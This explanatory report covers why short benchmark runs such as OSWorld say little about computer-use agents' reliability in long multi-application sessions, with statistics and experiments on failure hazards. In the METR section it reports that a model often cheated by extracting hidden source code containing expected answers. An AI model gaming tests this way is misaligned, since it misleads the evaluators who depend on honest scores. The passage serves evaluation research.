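# How computer-use agents behave in long sessions across several applications, and how to test it

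## Computer-use agents and the usual way of testing them

A computer-use agent is an AI model, together with the software around it, that carries out tasks by operating a computer. A person types an instruction, such as to file an expense claim or sort a folder of photographs, and the agent does this with the same screen, mouse, keyboard and command line a person would use. An agent's mistake can delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended transfer, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually stays in the text of its answer.

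Most tests of these agents use short tasks. The agent gets one task on a freshly prepared machine, a script checks the result, and the tester resets the machine before the next task. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of this kind, and the leading agents now pass more than four fifths of its tasks. People have started to give agents much longer tasks that span email, files, websites and terminals, on machines that nobody resets.

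### The loop of observing and acting

The software around the model is called the harness. It supplies the tools, keeps the history and runs a loop. In each cycle of the loop, called a step, the harness sends the model an observation of the computer, the model returns an action, and the harness executes it. The observation is a screenshot, the text output of a terminal, or an accessibility tree (the structured list of buttons, fields and labels that operating systems provide for screen readers and similar aids). In OSWorld, an action is either Python code that moves the mouse, clicks on a pixel, types text or presses keys, or one of three special commands: wait, declare the task done, or declare it impossible. Some harnesses allow several tool calls within a step, so the number of steps and the number of actions can differ a lot.

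In symbols, let $s_t$ be the full state of the machine at step $t$: every file, setting, open window and running program. The model never receives $s_t$. It receives a partial view of it, the observation $o_t$, and the agent picks its next action as

$$a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid I, h_t)$$

where $I$ is the instruction, $h_t$ is whatever the harness has kept of the observations and actions up to and including $o_t$, and $\pi$ is the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, count application memory, files, databases and the state of the network among the things that belong to $s_t$ and may not show on the screen. Some of these change while the agent is busy elsewhere. A permission prompt can appear after the agent has already formed its plan, to take an example from Chen, Liu and colleagues.

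The history $h_t$ has to fit into the model's context window, the maximum amount of text and images the model can process at once. This was a tight constraint in 2024. Xie and colleagues gave their agents only the three most recent observations and actions, and cut from the beginning if that was still too long. Nine in ten accessibility trees fit within about 6,000 tokens (word fragments, the unit in which models read text), but thirty observations of that size would take up 180,000 tokens. In a test on a tenth of the tasks, giving the agents more history as text raised their success rate, while giving them more old screenshots did not.

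Context windows have grown since, but a long enough session still fills any of them. Many harnesses then use compaction, which replaces the older history with a summary. The agent continues from the summary and the most recent steps, and anything the summary omits is lost from $h_t$. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an Italian report on the model that OpenAI released in September, describes a typical loss. In long sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compaction erased the reason an earlier fix had not worked. An experimental feature now lets the model keep notes from one context window to the next and recover requirements, failed attempts and test results from older messages. According to Business Today's *OpenAI has announced GPT 6 Astra, says the “AGI era” has arrived*, the model can also search the earlier conversation itself, so it does not depend on having written the right note.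 That should help, but the model will search only if something in the remaining history prompts it to.

Compaction shortens the agent's record of the session but does not change the state of the computer. If the agent moved a file at step 12, the file is still in its new place at step 400, whether or not the summary mentions it.

### Runs, sessions and horizons

People who write about agents don't always use terms like "run" and "session" the same way. In this report, a run is one attempt at one task, from the starting state until the agent or the test stops. A session is a continuous period of work that may include several tasks, and its effects remain in place for the next session. Persistent state is the files, records, settings and messages that stay changed after the step that changed them.

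*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, distinguishes sessions from runs in nearly the same way, but calls a run an "episode". It adds that a session can contain many episodes or none, and that one episode can span several sessions if the system keeps its state between them.

A surface is any application, website, device or interface through which an agent reads or changes something. One application can offer more than one surface. For example, an agent can edit a spreadsheet by clicking in its window or by running a Python script on the file. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed every OSWorld task by hand and judged that about 15% need only a terminal, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. A high score on this computer-use benchmark therefore partly reflects an agent's ability to write code.

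The horizon of a task is its length, measured either in dependent steps or in the time a skilled person would need. A task can be long by one measure and short by the other, because a script can do in one step what takes a person an hour of clicking.

Chen, Wang and Qu separate three properties that the literature tends to conflate. Horizon is a property of the task, and context length is a property of the model, namely how many tokens it can attend to at once. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and concerns whether information from one step or session is still available at a later one. A long horizon, a long context and long-term memory can each occur without the others. With a harness that summarises aggressively, an agent can complete a thousand-step task using a small context window, at some risk to correctness. A model with a very large window has no long-term memory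 if every session starts blank. A system that only stores its user's preferences has memory, but may never be given a long task. A larger context window therefore does not by itself make an agent reliable over long sessions.

### One OSWorld task from snapshot to score

Epoch AI describes an OSWorld task in which a user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big to click on and asks the agent to zoom out a little.

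A configuration file specifies which snapshot of a virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software) the test software should load. The snapshot holds the computer's exact state, "including the screen, memory, and disk", according to *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026). The experimenters in that study used snapshots to try several candidate actions from the same moment, rolling the machine back after each. Once the snapshot is running, OSWorld's setup commands can download files, open applications and adjust windows. For this task, the result is a spreadsheet open in LibreOffice Calc at a zoom of 260%.

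The agent then receives a screenshot, finds the zoom control, clicks it, checks the next screenshot and declares the task done. The test software carries out any final steps the configuration file specifies, such as saving an open document. A "getter" function retrieves the relevant item from the machine, here the zoom level, and an evaluator function compares it with what the task requires. The zoom level is lower than before, so the agent scores 1.

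The scoring rule is

$$R = g(s_T)$$

where $s_T$ is the state of the machine at the end of the run and $g$ is the evaluation script written for that task. Some scripts award a fraction for partial success. The rule has one exception: 30 of the 369 tasks are impossible by design, and there the agent earns its point by saying so.

The formula doesn't include anything that happened before $T$, so two runs that end in the same state get the same score, even if one of them opened the user's private mail along the way. $g$ also uses only part of $s_T$, the item that the getter pulled out. Epoch AI found that an agent passes the zoom task even if it shrinks the sheet to a useless 10%. It would also pass if it had deleted an unrelated folder, because the check covers only the zoom level. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that their evaluation functions did little to check for unnecessary damage, and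 that they had found no efficient way to detect side effects on a whole computer.

Scoring the end state was still a sensible choice, because earlier tests compared an agent's clicks with a recorded demonstration and marked it down for taking any other correct route. Training often relies on the end state too. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), the reward comes from a judge, a second model that decides whether the task succeeded based only on the instruction and the last screenshot.

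The rule also limits which tasks get into a test. Each task needs its own checking script, which took about two hours to write in OSWorld, and according to *OSReward* (2026), many tasks in real use have no checkable outcome.

### What the test holds fixed

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) lists three things that never vary in an OSWorld task: the initial snapshot, the goal and the evaluation script. The task also has a step limit, which ends the run if the agent has not ended it, and a reset before the next task erases everything the agent did. A run under these conditions is called a bounded run.

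The score depends partly on the step limit, which was 15 in the first experiments and is usually 100 today. In Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passes 42.9% of tasks with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The older Claude Sonnet 4's score rises from 31.2% with 15 steps to 43.9% with 50, then falls to 41.4% with 100.

Resetting the virtual machine makes the test repeatable, because any laboratory can start from the same state. But it does not reset live websites, which about a tenth of the tasks depend on, according to Epoch AI.

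### How big the tasks are, and how well agents do

OSWorld tasks are small. Computer science students who had not used the software before took a median of 111.94 seconds per task. Of the 369 tasks, 268 involve a single application. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a successor with much longer tasks, reports that the original averages 1.35 applications per task and that recent agents take roughly 30 steps on average. Epoch AI cites a median of six, but instead of the steps agents actually take, this counts the fewest clicks, text entries and key presses needed to complete a task. Only 5% of tasks need more than 50 such actions. A typical task is to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation.

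In 2024 the best agent passed 12.24% of the tasks, while the students passed 72.36%. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a score of 83.4% for Claude Opus 5 in September 2026. Yutori's 7 August copy of the official results shows the same score, with Claude Fable 5 ahead at 86.0%. The top entry, at 90.2%, is Intelligence Indeed's agent framework, a system built around a model that may also act by writing code. Steel.dev, another tracker, lists Claude Fable 5 at 85.0% in Anthropic's harness over five runs.

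These scores are from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test that the original team released in July 2025. Evaluators often run 361 tasks, since XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* site lets them skip eight that need Google Drive. With one run on 361 tasks, a score of 86% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so the order of the top few models means little.

The best agents now do better than the students did on short, self-contained desktop jobs, and the test has little left to measure. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. Some of these make a task unfairly hard and others make it too easy, so 90% isn't a strict ceiling, but a system at 86% or 90% is close to the point where its remaining failures are as likely to come from flaws in the test as from flaws in the agent. Developers have therefore moved on to other tests. OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's computer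 use on OSWorld 2.0, and its November announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives prominence to Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work.

### What people now ask agents to do

Companies market computer-use agents for larger tasks than zooming out of a spreadsheet. *OSWorld 2.0* names Anthropic's Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source agent OpenClaw as systems that browse the web, manage files, write and run code, and operate desktop applications for their users. OpenAI added GPT-6.2 Astra to ChatGPT Work, its product for professional tasks, on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Business Today lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising calendars among the uses of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent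 and aligned model'* describes a demonstration video in which the model orders food while coding a game.

Most published figures on how long agents work come from tests. Digitalic reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on part of OSWorld 2.0, a figure that comes from OpenAI's own simulations of response times. That is about twenty times the median time a person took on a task in the original OSWorld, and a working session may include several tasks.

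In a long session, each task starts from the state the previous one left. An email the agent sent by mistake stays sent, and a wrong date in a customer record remains until someone, possibly the same agent, relies on it. By then, the harness may have compacted the agent's context and dropped the step where the error occurred. An OSWorld run usually ends after about thirty steps, and the machine then returns to its snapshot. Which failures arise in longer sessions, and how many of them can such short tests reveal?

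## Why a short run in one application says little about a long session

A short test in one application can miss the failures of a long session for four reasons. The test may end before the failure happens. The failure may be too rare to appear in a few thousand steps. It may depend on conditions that never arise on a freshly reset machine. It may also involve two applications, when the test uses only one. These reasons rest on different assumptions, and repeating the same short test addresses only the second.

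### The run ends before the failure

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. Let $F$ be the step at which an agent first fails. The hazard $h(t)$ is the chance of failing at step $t$, given no failure before it, and the survival function $S(t)$ is the chance of getting through the first $t$ steps without failing:

$$h(t) = \Pr(F = t \mid F \ge t), \qquad S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\bigl(1 - h(k)\bigr)$$

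Suppose a test stops every run at step $T$. The probability that a run fails at step $t$ is $h(t)\,S(t-1)$, and the probability that it reaches the limit without failing is $S(T)$. Both depend only on the hazards from step 1 to step $T$, so the later hazards don't affect how likely any test result is. Statisticians call it censoring when observation ends before the event happens.

Suppose two agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each of their first 100 steps. After that, the first agent's chance stays the same, while the second's rises to 1 in 100 per step. Both fail in about 1% of 100-step runs, so no number of such runs would tell them apart. Over 1,000 steps, the first agent finishes without failing about 90% of the time, and the second about once in 8,500 attempts.

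The argument assumes only that the earlier hazards don't constrain the later ones. A tester who assumes a relationship between them, such as a constant hazard, can estimate what happens after step $T$, but the estimate is only as reliable as that assumption. Raising the step limit doesn't solve the problem either, because recent agents finish an OSWorld task after roughly thirty steps, so testers would still have no data on step 300.

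Censoring can also hide the consequences of a mistake made during the run. If an agent enters a wrong date at step 20 and relies on it at step 400, a run that ends at step 30 won't show the damage.

### How little a clean record rules out

Now suppose that every step has the same unknown chance $p$ of failure, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ steps in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

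$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A hundred clean runs of 30 steps make 3,000 clean steps, which give a 95% upper confidence bound on the hazard of about 0.001 per step. At that hazard, the chance of at least one failure in a 3,000-step session is $1 - 0.999^{3000}$, or about 95%. The two 95% figures match because the session is as long as all the test runs combined. A clean record of any length is therefore consistent, at 95% confidence, with a 95% chance of failure in a session of the same total length.

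The agent's true hazard may be far lower, but the test may be too small to show it. If an agent completed all 361 OSWorld tasks without a failure, at thirty steps each, the upper bound on its hazard would be about 0.00028, which still allows a 56% chance of failure over 3,000 steps. To show with the same confidence that at most 5% of such sessions fail, a tester needs about 175,000 steps without a failure, or roughly 5,900 short runs or 59 full sessions. Both options take the same number of steps, so if the hazard is constant, long runs have no statistical advantage, and short ones are easier to run in parallel.

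Steps within a run are rarely independent, because an agent that misunderstands a task will go wrong at several steps in a row. Counting runs instead of steps avoids this problem, but 100 clean runs only put an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate per task, and at that rate a session of 100 tasks again has a 95% chance of at least one failure. The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every failure, which OSWorld's narrow checks do not guarantee.

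### Conditions that do not arise on a fresh machine

An agent's hazard depends on its situation. If $x$ stands for a kind of situation, such as "the context has just been compacted", $q_t(x)$ for the chance of being in it at step $t$ given no failure so far, and $\eta(x)$ for the chance of failing there, then

$$h(t) = \sum_x q_t(x)\,\eta(x)$$

We can use short runs to estimate $\eta(x)$ only for the situations that occur in them. Repeating the runs adds no information about a situation that never occurs.

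Compaction is the clearest example of what a short run misses. At 6,000 tokens per observation, a context window of a million tokens holds about 165 observations, far more than a run of thirty steps produces. Files also accumulate, so after fifty tasks a folder may hold three versions of the same report, two of them the agent's own drafts, and the agent has to pick the right one. A website that logs users out after an hour will interrupt a day's work several times, but a five-minute run ends before the first logout. A colleague may also change a request halfway through the work, which happens in a test only if the test includes such messages.

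Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, sorted agents' failures on tasks of increasing length into seven categories and marked some categories as rare in short tasks. Misread instructions and false assumptions occurred in tasks of any length, but failures of planning and memory, such as losing track of a constraint in the instructions, came to dominate as the tasks grew longer.

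A short run from a clean snapshot provides no evidence of how well an agent will handle compaction or an expired login. A tester can get some evidence by starting a short run with a nearly full context, a cluttered disk or a login that is about to expire. But the tester has to think of each condition beforehand, and the clutter an agent produces over a long session is hard to imitate.

### Passing data and authority between applications

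$n$ surfaces form $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, and in each pair something can pass from the first surface to the second. Five surfaces, such as email, a browser, a spreadsheet, a file manager and a terminal, make 20 pairs, and a test that stays on one surface covers none of them.

Data can pass between applications, as when an agent copies an amount from an email into a spreadsheet and the decimal comma becomes a thousands separator. Authority can also pass between them, as when the agent finds a password in a file that lets it act on a website. The risks depend on the direction of transfer. Text that moves from a web page into the agent's email may be an instruction planted by a stranger, while copying text from email to a web page may make a private message public.

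The argument assumes that some failures appear only when an agent works across a pair of surfaces. In the decimal-comma example, the agent reads the email correctly and types correctly into the spreadsheet, yet the amount is wrong. The number of pairs grows quickly as surfaces are added. Twenty surfaces make 380 ordered pairs, which is more than the number of tasks in OSWorld, most of which involve a single application. Many pairs resemble each other, so a tester may not need a separate test for each. Data can also move through longer chains, such as from an email through a spreadsheet to a payment form, and five surfaces allow 60 such chains of three.

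A short test can cover a transfer between two applications if it includes both. A test confined to one application misses the transfer because of its narrow scope, and its length matters little.

### METR's time horizon

Even if all four arguments are right, short tests might still help predict failure in long runs. If success falls regularly with task length, a curve fitted to shorter tasks can be extended to longer ones. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, maintains the best-known curve of this kind.

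METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\beta \log_2 (t/H_{50})}}$$

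Here $t$ is the time a human needs, $H_{50}$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time (its "50% time horizon"), and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average $\beta$ of roughly 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. For some benchmarks, human time hardly predicts success. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if $\beta$ is below 0.25 for more than half the models.

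The horizon has grown fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original analysis of March 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was about 12 hours. Cotra predicted in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but within weeks considered that much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The original paper found that the horizon doubled every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months.

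However, the individual estimates have become very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) published three estimates in June because the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the attempts in which it cheated as failures gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

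The tests have too few long tasks, and METR regards any measurement above 16 hours with this set as unreliable. The January 2026 version has 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the other times are estimates. An update in November added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

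A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans 12 hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so the figure does not mean that an agent can work unattended for 12 hours. METR also counts only coherent tasks that nobody could easily split up, so solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Much everyday computer use falls between a single coherent task and a set of independent ones. Three people could book a trip, answer a complaint and update a budget in parallel, but an agent that does all three in one session uses the same inbox, files and logins, and a mistake in one task can spoil the others.

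### The half-life model

METR's curve describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation: an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, with minutes again measured by how long a human would take. Survival then declines exponentially, as in radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

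$$S(t) = 2^{-t/H_{50}}, \qquad \frac{H_p}{H_q} = \frac{\ln p}{\ln q}$$

The second formula converts the horizon for one success rate $q$ into the horizon for any other rate $p$. The 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 = 0.32$ times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was 0.25 (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

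The model fits a task made up of a series of subtasks, all of which must succeed, and an agent that rarely recovers from a mistake. If this description were accurate, a tester could measure the hazard on ten-minute tasks and use it to calculate the success rate for ten-hour tasks.

Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption by fitting METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter $k$ that lets the hazard change:

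$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/H_{50})^k}$$

When $k = 1$, this is Ord's model, in which the hazard is constant. The hazard falls as $t$ grows if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard.

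The table shows what the three curves predict for agents with the same 50% horizon.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | METR's logistic curve, $\beta = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H_{50}/100$ | 99.3% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| $H_{50}/10$ | 93.3% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| $H_{50}$ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| $4 \times H_{50}$ | 6.3% | 20.3% | 23.1% |
| $10 \times H_{50}$ | 0.1% | 6.3% | 12.0% |

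The curves' predictions differ most at the ends, which matter most to someone who wants to leave an agent unattended. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the longest task an agent completes 99% of the time would take a human about ten minutes under constant hazard and about 40 seconds under the Weibull curve. METR's data do not show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well, and Ord notes that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell them apart by their failure rates on easy tasks.

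The falling hazard in METR's data does not show that an agent that gets through the first hour of a long session is likely to get through the second. The data compare different tasks, each started afresh, and record whether a run succeeded, not when it went wrong.

Ord had already pointed out another way to get the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours, with a constant hazard within each task. Average success is then 72% at one hour and 25% at ten hours, whereas a single constant hazard fitted to the one-hour figure would predict less than 4% at ten hours. The combined curve flattens even though the hazard doesn't fall during any task.

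METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that tasks differ this much. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of a given length had the same constant hazard, GPT-5 would succeed in all six runs on at most 7% of these tasks. Much of the failure therefore depends on which task the agent gets rather than on bad luck during the run.

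### When the curve can be continued

The time a task takes a person is an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly with that logarithm elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Extrapolating from tasks in the flat region would greatly overestimate how well models do on longer tasks.

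The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The trend across models is therefore more reliable than any one model's horizon, but the horizon is what someone needs to judge whether an agent will get through a given session.

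Other critics object to the tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks penalize mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that workplace tasks connect to other tasks and people, and that goals may change along the way. Under these workplace conditions, an early mistake can do lasting damage. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

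Data from real use support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under the constant hazard that the half-life model assumes, doubling the task length should have cut success from 46% to 21%, so success fell more slowly than the model predicts. But the agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, while METR's most cautious estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June was a 50% horizon of 11 hours. The tasks and scoring differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show that a horizon measured on one kind of work guarantees little about another. Naam argues this at length in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and finds that the gap between such data and extrapolations of METR's chart is widening.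 Results for desktop work on OSWorld 2.0 also depart from the time-horizon pattern.

A short run can predict a long one when the failure rate is stable, or changes in a known way, and both involve the same kinds of situations. Suppose an agent has to enter 500 receipts, each in its own online form, and the harness starts every receipt with an empty context. If the agent gets one receipt in a thousand wrong, it will get all 500 right about 61% of the time, and a short test is enough to predict this. Now suppose the agent enters the same receipts into one spreadsheet in a single session. If it shifts a column at receipt 40, the remaining 460 may all be wrong, and after compaction it may lose track of which receipts it has entered. The error rate on single receipts doesn't predict either problem. Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether any general theory can predict long-run reliability.

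### What short tests miss in principle

Short runs can reveal failures that occur late in a long session if they start from points saved during one. If a tester copies the agent's history and the machine's state at step 2,970 and runs the agent for thirty steps from there, that run has the same chances of failure as the session's own next thirty steps, because the agent's choices and the computer's responses depend only on what was copied. This does not hold when they also depend on live websites, clocks or other people, which a snapshot does not include.

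A short run from a clean snapshot, however often the tester repeats it, gives no information about hazards after its last step, situations that never arise in it, or damage that appears only later. A test in one application also cannot reveal a faulty transfer to another. A short test could reveal such a fault if it included a second application, and starting from a prepared snapshot would cover the conditions late in a session that the tester can foresee.

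A short test can find rare failures that happen in ordinary situations, but it may need thousands of runs. For a laboratory with many machines, that may be easier than running 59 long sessions. It works only if the chance of failure at each step of a long session stays what it was in the first thirty steps, and only long runs can check that.

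## Experiments that vary the length of a task

An experimenter can test whether an agent's chance of failure changes as a task goes on by lengthening tasks that the agent already does well. Most such experiments use text without a screen, and have a model add up numbers or trade imaginary shares. This allows exact control over the length and the history, but leaves out everything that can go wrong between a model and an application. A few experiments lengthen tasks on real websites, command lines and desktops.

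### HORIZON

Wang and colleagues built HORIZON, a set of more than 700 tasks arranged in families of increasing length. They measure length by the intrinsic horizon $H^*$, the smallest number of effective actions a perfect agent would need to finish the task. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under 200 dollars has an $H^*$ of 8, even if an agent takes fifty clicks to do it.

They lengthen tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that the agent can't skip, such as a permission check before it changes a file. Breadth extension joins $s$ independent tasks into one:

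$$H^*_{\text{breadth}}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{s} H^*_i + \varepsilon(s)$$

Here $\varepsilon(s)$ counts the extra actions needed to switch between tasks and to check that one has not disturbed another.

The tasks cover websites, a command line, database queries and a simulated pair of robot arms. The website and command-line tasks are real computer use, although the web agent picks page elements by number from a text description. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 36.3% of 3,132 runs. Success fell as tasks grew longer in all four domains, dropping sharply after a few extensions.

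With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three levels, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. Simple compounding of errors can't explain this. At a 93% success rate per short task, GPT-5-mini's chance of getting every task right would fall to 41% only after about twelve in a row. But in these tests the model writes the whole plan before the arms move and never sees the result. A computer-use agent gets a new observation after every step, so it has chances to correct itself.

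The comparison between domains is harder to interpret. Web agents collapsed after very few extensions, while command-line and database agents held up longer. However, Wang and colleagues used breadth extension for websites and robot arms, and depth extension for the command line and databases. One more level adds a whole task on a website but only one or two permission checks on the command line, so the web agents may have collapsed early because their tasks grew faster. For websites and the command line, they also started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. It will have solved some of these by luck, which makes the first drop look larger than it is.

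A judge model read the record of each failed run and assigned the failure to one of the paper's seven categories. On 40 test records, the judge's agreement with a human expert was 0.84 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two human experts was lower, at 0.61. Planning errors made up 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude's. GPT-5-mini's next most common problem was limited memory, at 18%, compared with 2% for Claude. Claude more often missed or misread changes in its environment (33%).

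These figures don't support the conclusion that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, because Wang and colleagues break failures down by domain and by model, not by length. They also say that small early mistakes typically build up in long tasks, yet the judge found this in only 0.1% of command-line failures and in none elsewhere. One figure caption even attributes the two models' results to GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. There is good evidence that success falls as tasks get longer, but it is still a hypothesis that the causes of failure change too.

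### Long execution with the plan supplied

An agent may fail a long task because it plans badly or because it makes mistakes while carrying out a good plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed the need to plan. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of several common words. They then named one word per turn, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

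If the chance of a mistake were the same at every step, as in Ord's half-life model, 99% accuracy per step would give a 50% horizon of 69 steps, and 99.9% would give 693. The "illusion" in the title is that this improvement would look small on a short test, even though it would make the horizon ten times longer.

In the experiment, however, accuracy per turn fell as the turns went on. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors. When every earlier answer was correct, small models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect under this condition. When the history contained wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even in the largest models. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground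 Truth* (2026) likewise found separate effects of length and earlier errors when models write long texts.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect of earlier errors, even when every past answer was wrong. Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. GPT-5 completed 2,176 additions in a turn at 80% accuracy or better, against 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 15-turn limit therefore no longer applies, but earlier errors may still affect models. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that failed attempts in the context lowered the performance of 11 models on reasoning tasks by 10–20%.

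Two later experiments used longer chains of steps, though with open models much less capable than frontier models. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to update a count, add two numbers and recognise whether the record's code had appeared before. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, and errors in the sums rose little, if at all. The hazard of an error in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 after it.

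The model recognised codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier at least as well late in the run as early on. Some of the extra errors involved codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, which can't happen near the start. The model also reported new codes as repeats 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first. A test of the first 150 steps would have missed most of these errors. Other text in the context also matters. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count failed in all 20 runs.

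In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 tool calls. The model had to carry four large numbers from call to call, and a single wrong digit would make every later result wrong. With one provider, 34 of 105 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those answers were correct. The reported success rate of 62% excludes the 71 runs without an answer, some of which were aborted development runs, so the true rate is between 20% and 62%. Success fell sharply when the harness removed the model's earlier reasoning from the history, so the measured horizon depends on the harness as well as the model.

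These text tasks can show which part of execution gets worse as tasks get longer, but they can't give an error rate for desktop work, where a spreadsheet keeps the running total and the agent can reread it.

### Goals in a long history

An agent can also carry out each step correctly while losing sight of its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this "goal drift" in a text simulation of share trading. They told the model to minimise a portfolio's carbon emissions, but first to pursue profit until the fund reached a target. They varied the length of the profit phase, then observed the model for ten steps to see whether it returned to its original goal.

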